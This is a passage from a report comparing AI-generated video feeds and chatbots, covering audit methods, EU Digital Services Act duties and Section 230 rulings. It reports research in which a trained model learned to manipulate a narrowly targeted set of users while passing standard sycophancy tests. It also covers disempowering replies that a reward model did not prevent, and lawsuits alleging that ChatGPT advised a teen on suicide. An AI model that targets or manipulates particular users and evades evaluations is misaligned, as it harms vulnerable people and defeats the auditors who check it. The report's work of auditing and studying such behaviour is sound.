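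They also tested whether a reward model would encourage disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit such replies, generated up to 32 drafts for each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best one (best-of-N sampling). Choosing from more drafts did not much change how common disempowering replies were. This reward model did not favour disempowerment as strongly as the thumbs data might suggest, but it did not prevent it either. The model that classified the replies was sometimes inconsistent, which makes the result less certain.

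Sharma and colleagues did not report whether people who had these conversations used Claude more afterwards.

### Sora and Vibes

If generated posts hold people's attention better than human-made ones, a feed made entirely of generated videos might do well. In September 2025, OpenAI launched one as a separate app called Sora, and Meta launched another called Vibes. *Introducing Vibes* (Meta, 2025) describes it as a feed in the Meta AI app where people create, share and remix short AI-generated videos.

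Sora reached the top of the US App Store soon after its launch. Sensor Tower, an app analytics firm, counted more than 8 million downloads in the last three months of 2025, according to Fudan University. Monthly downloads peaked at more than 3 million in November and fell to about 1.1 million by February 2026, according to data from Appfigures, another analytics firm, reported by IBTimes UK. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) reports that downloads fell by 32% in December, when most apps do well, and that users were also spending less in the app.

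These figures show that fewer new people were trying Sora. They do not measure retention, because download counts do not record how often existing users return.

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. It scheduled the app and website to close on 26 April, and the service that let other developers use the model to close on 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

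It is hard to tell from the closure how much demand there was for generated video. Axios reported in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) that Sora used a great deal of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. Axios also reported in *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) that OpenAI was moving its attention to business customers ahead of a possible stock market listing. Sora might have survived if it had been more popular or cheaper to run. A feed can show one existing video to millions of people, while a system that made a new video for each viewer would have to pay for each one. This cost is hardly a disadvantage for short text replies.

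Vibes has lasted longer. Meta extended it to Europe and was testing a separate Vibes app in February 2026. In August 2026, Meta still had a help page on removing videos from that app. Meta has said little about how many people watch. According to TechCrunch's *Meta tests a standalone app for its AI-generated 'Vibes' videos*, Meta would not give specific numbers but said Vibes had performed well and that use of Meta AI had grown steadily since the launch. People also use the Meta AI app for its assistant, so this growth may have had little to do with the videos.

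Meta also reported that the amount of content people generated in the app tripled between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. Social Media Today's *Do you want to scroll through an endless feed* (2026) points out that the comparison is misleading because Vibes did not exist in 2024. The figure also does not measure how much people watched.

Neither company has therefore shown that generated videos keep people more engaged than human-made ones. Sora's falling downloads are some evidence against this, but a new app also has to compete with TikTok and Instagram, where people already have accounts and follow others. To compare the two kinds of video fairly, a company could put generated clips into the feeds of randomly chosen users of an established app and measure how long those users watched and how often they came back.

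Such a test would still leave out the main theoretical advantage of generation, which is writing or drawing something for one person. On Vibes, someone types a request and other people see the result. The feed then adjusts its suggestions to each viewer's tastes, according to The Decoder's *Meta launches AI video feed "Vibes" in Europe*. A viewer scrolling through Vibes is therefore using an ordinary ranked feed of generated videos. The weak demand for Sora's videos does not show how people would respond to videos made for them.

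### Time spent on feeds and chatbots

Feeds and chatbots can also be compared by the average time people spend on them, but comparable figures are hard to find. Users with normal personalization spent nearly seven hours a month on the Indian video app, or about 14 minutes a day. OpenAI has instead publicized the number of people who use ChatGPT, which passed 800 million a week in 2025. Published tests at the companion app Chai give percentage changes in conversation length, which cannot be converted into minutes per day.

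Even precise averages would be weak evidence of the effect of ranking or generation. Users of the Indian app still spent about two-thirds as much time on it without personalization. Similarly, some people who talk to a companion app for an hour a day may be lonely and would spend a long time with any chatbot, however its developer had trained it.

People open a video feed to pass the time and an assistant to get a task done. A better assistant finishes the task sooner, but users may then bring it more tasks, so the total time they spend with it could rise or fall.

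Averages also depend on which users stay, as Meta's measure of depth does. If an app loses its light users, its average rises even though total use falls. Companion apps with a small, devoted audience could have higher averages than general assistants for this reason alone.

Long use doesn't show that people benefit either. In 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab describes this link as a correlation, so heavy use may have harmed people, or people who were already struggling may have turned to ChatGPT more often.

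## Audits: what outsiders can check in a feed and in an assistant

Companies hold the records that would settle most questions about their products, and they publish little. Outside auditors therefore use indirect methods, most of which have a version for feeds and a version for assistants:

| Approach | Feed | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pose as a user | Test accounts | Repeated prompts, benchmarks, simulated users with histories |
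| Collect records of real use | Donated viewing data | Donated chats, or totals calculated by the developer |
| Change what people see | Browser tools that re-rank posts | Chatbots built for an experiment |
| Inspect the system | Published ranking code | Downloadable model weights |
| Read the user's profile | Lists of interests | Lists of saved memories |

### Posing as a user

Researchers can audit a feed with test accounts. Software gives each account an age and a location, watches or skips posts according to a script, and records what the feed shows next. Two accounts with the same script still receive different posts, so auditors also run identical pairs to measure how much feeds differ by chance. Test accounts lack a real person's friends and history, and platforms try to detect and block them.

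Auditing an assistant takes less preparation than auditing a feed. An auditor can send one prompt hundreds of times to see how much the replies vary by chance, then add earlier messages or notes about the user and see whether the replies change by more than that. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues) similarly compares replies to customers with and without money trouble.

If a harmful reply appears once in 1,000 attempts, an auditor needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An auditor who doesn't know which users to imitate needs many more. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, one model learned to target people who liked red, a trait few auditors would think to check. Ten yes-or-no facts about a user make 1,024 possible profiles, so testing each profile with 100 prompts, ten times each, would take more than a million replies.

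Benchmarks make audits of assistants easier to repeat. Every model gets the same prompts and is scored by the same rules, so auditors can compare products or successive versions of one product. Feeds have no close equivalent because the available posts keep changing. But a developer can train a model to do well on a published benchmark, and the standard sycophancy tests missed the targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues had produced.

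### Collecting records of real use

Many platforms let users download their data, and European law gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Volunteers can donate these files to researchers or install a browser extension that records their feeds. The records come from real people with real histories, but they usually omit the posts the ranker did not select. Milli and colleagues partly solved this problem by also collecting the newest tweets from accounts each user followed.

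A donated chat is more complete in one respect, since it contains both the user's message and the assistant's reply, but it is also much more private. People may withhold the conversations about illness, sex or loneliness that an auditor most needs to read, and those who donate everything may differ from those who refuse.

A developer can avoid this selection by having a model classify all conversations and reporting only totals, as Anthropic did in its study of disempowerment. But then the developer chooses the questions, and outsiders can't check the answers. As a possible compromise, outside researchers could write the classification instructions, and the developer could run them and return the totals. The researchers would still need a way to confirm that the developer had included all the relevant conversations.

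### Changing what people see

Browser tools such as the one Stray and colleagues used let researchers run experiments on a live feed without the company's permission.

A similar tool could edit an assistant's replies before the user reads them. But the edited text would not match the model's record of the conversation, so the model's next reply might make no sense. Researchers usually build a separate chatbot instead and vary one trait, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth. That shows how warmth affects people, but not how warm ChatGPT is or whether it is warmer with some users than others.

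### Reading code, weights and profiles

X's published code shows its ranking formula and the actions it predicts more clearly than any number of test accounts could. Bekavac and Mayer found that outsiders still cannot fully reconstruct the components that filter and rank posts. Even complete code would not show whether a ranker treats lonely people differently, because a trained network can infer loneliness from what people watch without any line of code mentioning it. To check, auditors would need that network and realistic user records to run through it.

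The closest equivalent for an assistant is a model whose weights anyone can download. An auditor can run it privately and calculate the exact probability of a particular reply under each of two user histories, without sampling thousands of replies. If the developer also releases an earlier version, the auditor can test what changed in training.

Developers of some widely used assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, don't release their models' weights. Even when weights are available, they don't include the standing instructions, memory and safety filters that a company adds to the model in its product.

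Some products also show users part of their own profile. Instagram and Facebook list subjects they associate with a user, but the ranker may rely on something else, such as the long lists of numbers that represented tastes on the Indian video app. ChatGPT can show its saved memories as sentences. An auditor can delete one, ask the same question again and compare the replies, although ChatGPT may also draw on past chats that do not appear in the saved memories.

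### An example: testing for different treatment of lonely users

To check whether a feed or an assistant encourages lonely people to withdraw further from others, auditors can count the posts or replies that do this, such as a video claiming that friends always let you down or a reply praising someone for skipping a family party. Using the same definition for both products makes the results easier to compare.

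For a feed, the auditors could take these steps:

1. Create pairs of accounts with the same age, city, type of phone and hours of use.
2. For a week, have one account in each pair linger on videos about being alone and the other on an equally popular subject, such as gardening.
3. In the second week, have both accounts scroll at the same steady speed, and record 50 posts from each.
4. Ask coders who do not know which account received a post to mark whether it encourages withdrawal.
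5. Compare the two groups, using a few pairs with identical behaviour to measure chance differences.

For an assistant, they would change the user's history instead:

1. Write 100 requests that anyone might send, such as asking whether to go to a cousin's party.
2. Write two histories for each request, alike in length and style, with only one suggesting that the user is lonely.
3. Send each request ten times with each history, in random order and in a fresh conversation every time.
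4. Remove any mention of the history from the replies and have coders mark them.
5. Compare the two sets of replies to each request, then average the differences.

The sample needed depends on the size of the difference. If p₁ and p₂ are the true rates for the two groups, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

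independent observations in each group. For invented rates of 10% and 15%, n is about 680.

Posts in one feed are not independent, because an account that gets one gloomy video is likely to get another. If the correlation between posts from the same account is 0.05, the auditors need 3.45 times as many posts as they would if posts were independent, or 48 accounts per group. If the correlation is 0.2, they need 148 accounts per group.

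The assistant test needs 2,000 replies, which a program could collect in a day. Sending the same requests with both histories removes differences between requests, but the effect of loneliness may still vary from one request to another. The figure of 2,000 is based on an assumed standard deviation of 10 percentage points for this variation.

Auditors need more replies to test for behaviour that appears late in a conversation. If the behaviour appears only after 20 messages, the two conversations will have diverged by then, so each whole conversation counts as one observation. The auditors would need about 1,360 conversations, or 27,000 replies.

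Coding errors increase the number of observations an audit needs. If coders catch 80% of the posts or replies that encourage withdrawal and wrongly mark 5% of the others, true rates of 10% and 15% are measured as 12.5% and 16.3%. Detecting this smaller gap takes about twice as many observations.

Several confounders could produce a false result:

| Confounder | Feed | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Videos about being alone may encourage withdrawal more often, whoever watches them | A history about loneliness may change what the reply discusses |
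| Supply | Creators may have posted few hopeful videos that week | None, because the model writes the reply |
| Timing | News events change what people post | The developer may update the model during the test |
| Realism | Lonely people may not scroll as the script does | Lonely people may never mention being lonely |
| Access | The platform may treat new accounts differently | The version for programmers may lack the app's memory and instructions |

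A third group of accounts, which linger on videos about chronic illness, could help with the first problem. If they also receive more posts encouraging withdrawal, the feed may simply favour gloomy material. For the same reason, the auditors could give the assistant a third history about illness.

Auditors must also decide which differences in treatment are bad. An assistant that suggests a local club only to lonely users treats them differently, but probably to their benefit.

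Donated records would show what feeds and assistants give people who really are lonely. Suppose a questionnaire identifies one donor in five as lonely, and the share of posts encouraging withdrawal varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Detecting an average difference of 2 points between lonely donors and the rest would take about 1,200 donors. If only one in ten had asked an assistant for personal advice, the same test on chats would take about 12,000. Both tests would show only a correlation, since lonely people may follow different accounts, go online at different hours and ask different questions.

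### What makes generated replies harder or easier to check

Many people can see the same post in a feed, so a journalist can link to it and others can confirm that it exists. A generated reply may appear only once, to one person. Even if that person publishes it, the company can say that it was a rare output, and repeating the prompt may produce something harmless. An auditor can answer this objection by running the prompt many times and measuring how often the reply occurs, but only if the auditor can also reproduce the conversation and memories that led to it.

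Replies are also harder to score than rankings. *Toward Holistic Evaluation of Recommender Systems Powered by Generative Models* (Deldjoo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers normally test a ranker against items that users chose. A generated recommendation may have no single correct version, so people or another model must judge it. The paper adds that continual updates can make earlier test results obsolete.

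The influence may also be spread across many small choices of wording. An assistant could be slightly warmer towards lonely users in every reply without writing a sentence an auditor would mark as harmful. Auditors can detect this statistically by training a classifier on some of the replies to tell which user history produced each one, then testing it on the rest. If it is right clearly more than half the time, the replies differ in some way, and the auditors can look for what the classifier used, though they still have to show that the difference affects people.

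An auditor who wants to know how an assistant handles a situation can create that situation immediately. With a feed, the auditor has to wait for suitable posts to appear and cannot see which posts the ranker had to choose from. If a test account receives mostly angry posts, the ranker may favour anger, or most of the available posts may have been angry. An auditor testing an assistant has no outside pool of posts to reconstruct, though an assistant that searches the web depends on the pages it finds.

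Assistants also usually keep a written record of conversations, so a user can reopen one from last month, whereas a feed rarely lists everything the user scrolled past. The record helps a user who wants to complain and a court that orders a company to hand over evidence, but it does little for an auditor without access to the user's account.

### European rights of access

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders some rights to inspect large online services. Article 27 requires online platforms to state in their terms the main criteria their recommender systems use. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties, including risk assessments, yearly independent audits and access to internal data for approved researchers (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). The companies choose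 and hire their own auditors.

These duties already apply to Facebook and other very large feeds. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a first for an AI chatbot according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so they did not yet apply in December 2026. ChatGPT has been subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024.

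| Duty | What it covers in a feed | What it may cover in ChatGPT from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) | Effects of ranking on elections, minors and well-being | The same risks from search, and possibly from chat |
| Offer an option without profiling (Article 38) | For example, a chronological feed | Possibly a chat with memory switched off |
| Publish a repository of ads (Article 39) | Ads and how advertisers targeted them | Ads shown below replies |
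| Give approved researchers data (Article 40(4)) | Internal data relevant to systemic risks | The same, though the scope is disputed |
| Give other qualifying researchers public data (Article 40(12)) | Public posts and reactions | Little, because most replies are private |

It is unclear how far these rules apply beyond search. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the designation does not cover most conversations. For example, asking ChatGPT for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the law, but discussing whom to vote for may not. The lonely user's question about a cousin's party could also fall outside it, because the model can answer without searching the web.

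Article 34 of the DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems". In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue that the chat function could be one of those systems, which would extend the assessment beyond search. Even if it is not, they expect the assessment to cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. Including chat would matter because the 159.1 million people who use ChatGPT's search in the EU are only some of its users there.

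Researchers have already used these rights to study generated text. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is using Article 40(4) to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, draw readers away from news sites. But a study of how ChatGPT treats lonely users would need private conversations, so the researchers and OpenAI would have to agree on how to protect that data.

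Some duties are hard to apply to conversations. Olaizola Rosenblat thinks using memory from earlier sessions should count as profiling, so letting users turn memory off might satisfy Article 38. But even with memory off, a person can reveal their job, an illness and their political views in a single conversation, and the assistant will use all of them in its next reply. It is unclear how a chatbot could offer an alternative that ignores what the user has just written.

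Outsiders could learn more from the advertising rule, Article 39. A week before the designation, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in 31 markets. Advertisers supply "context hints" that describe the conversations in which they want their ads to appear. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that publishing the hints would show whether advertisers can ask for their ads to appear beside conversations about health or personal relationships. OpenAI might object that Article 39 covers only ads aimed at particular groups of people.

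### Section 230 and third-party posts

Researchers in the United States have no comparable general right to obtain platform data, so lawsuits are one of the main ways to get internal documents. Section 230, part of a law passed in 1996, often stops a case before the platform has to hand them over. It bars treating a platform as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024). Courts have used the rule to dismiss claims of defamation, negligence and housing discrimination.

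Users' posts clearly count as information from someone else, but it has been harder to settle whether ranking them adds anything of the company's own. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Twitter was not made liable for a terrorist attack by its algorithm's recommendations of posts by the Islamic State group. The Court relied on anti-terrorism law and did not decide how Section 230 applies to recommendations.

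Section 230 does not protect a company from claims about information it helped create or develop. A generated reply may qualify as such information because the company's model produces the words. But the user writes the prompt, and may have asked for exactly the statement that caused harm. Law professor Eric Goldman has suggested that courts might treat the user and the model as "some kind of co-creators", according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026).

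Two rulings on Facebook ads show the difference. A federal judge in California issued both on 24 March 2026, and Goldman describes them in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). In both cases, scammers had used Facebook ads to push up the price of Chinese penny stocks before selling their shares.

In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Facebook's algorithm had amplified scammers' ads. The judge dismissed the claims under Section 230, reasoning that the scammers alone had created the false statements and Meta had only helped distribute them.

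In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had generated some of the text and images in the scam ads. The judge refused to apply Section 230 at that stage because he considered the tool's new wording to be Meta's own creation, even though the scammers had supplied the idea.

*How to Survive a Section 230 Defense* (Smith, Mottahed and Fisher, 2026) explains that the *Bouck* decision built on *Forrest v. Meta*, a 2024 case in which another judge rejected the same defence because Meta's tools allegedly shaped the ads' appearance. The *Bouck* plaintiffs had a stronger argument because they said AI had written part of the content.

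The plaintiffs in *Bouck* still lost. In June, the judge dismissed their case because federal securities law barred their state-law claims. Their argument that Meta had helped write the ads overcame the company's Section 230 defense, but it also turned the case into one about false statements in the sale of shares. The March ruling only assumed that their allegations were true, so no court found that Meta had written the fraudulent text.

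### Rulings on chatbots

*Bouck* concerned ads rather than conversations. In October 2025, Fortune reported that no court had yet ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content. The best-known early chatbot case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, did not settle the question. Semafor reported that Character.AI had raised Section 230 as a defence and that the judge had not directly addressed it, while a source quoted by Fortune said the company had not raised it.

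In *Garcia*, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. The court let the company assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the output was protected speech, according to the National Law Review. It also treated the chatbot as a product, because the plaintiffs had complained about specific design features. Product liability law does not normally apply to services, which may be why OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in its own cases.

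Lawyers disagree about how courts will apply Section 230 to generative AI. *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (Munger, Tolles & Olson, 2026) summarizes the view that courts have become more reluctant to dismiss a case early when an AI tool allegedly contributed to unlawful content. The law firm Crowell & Moring argues that Section 230 does cover generative AI, comparing such systems to the neutral tools that courts have protected. This comparison is weaker when a model adds something new, as alleged in *Bouck*, than when it repeats what a user or website supplied. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was "even the right framework".

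A German court has made a similar distinction under different law. In 2026, the Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews. The summaries had linked the publishers to scams, although none of the cited websites did. Techdirt reports that the court considered the summaries Google's own content, unlike an ordinary list of search results.

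### How feed cases get past Section 230

Section 230 has not protected feeds from every lawsuit. Some plaintiffs avoid it by challenging the design of a feed instead of the posts in it. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that in November 2025 a California judge rejected social media companies' Section 230 arguments and sent three cases about young users' mental health to trial. A young woman later won a verdict against Meta and Google in Los Angeles. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta asked the judge to overturn it, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms.

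That argument is hard to assess without an experiment. When the Indian video app stopped tailoring its feed, people used it much less, even though the videos were the same. Ranking therefore had a large effect of its own there, but that effect depended on having videos people wanted to watch.

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a judge denies it Section 230 immunity. The case can then move on to discovery, where each side must hand over relevant evidence, so the ruling may bring more documents into court. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that smaller services will struggle to pay for long cases and may remove lawful posts to avoid them.

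### What leaks and lawsuits have revealed

The most useful documents about feeds came from leaks, such as the one that revealed how many points Facebook gave each kind of interaction. Auditors with test accounts could have noticed that posts with long comments did well, but could hardly have worked out the exact points.

Nothing as detailed is public about the rewards used to train an assistant. The employees who described GPT-4o's training to reporters did not reveal how much weight each reward had.

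Lawsuits over chatbots have mainly revealed conversations. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT advised him on how to end his life, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI responded that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his full chat history showed it had not caused his death, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports. Both sides rely on the chat record, which can establish what ChatGPT wrote but not what would have happened if he hadn't used it.

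Courts can also make a company hand over another person's chats. In a 2026 stalking case, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give a woman's lawyers her former boyfriend's chat logs within about a week, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Outside researchers have no comparable power to obtain a particular user's conversations.

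The chats in these cases come from people who suffered serious harm, so outsiders cannot use them to estimate how often ChatGPT behaves this way with other users. Nor can they tell from the chats why it did so. To establish that approval signals were responsible, they would need the reward models, the training data and the results of A/B tests. In early 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, partly so that the plaintiffs could share discovery, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The plaintiffs can request such records, although OpenAI can ask the court to keep them confidential.
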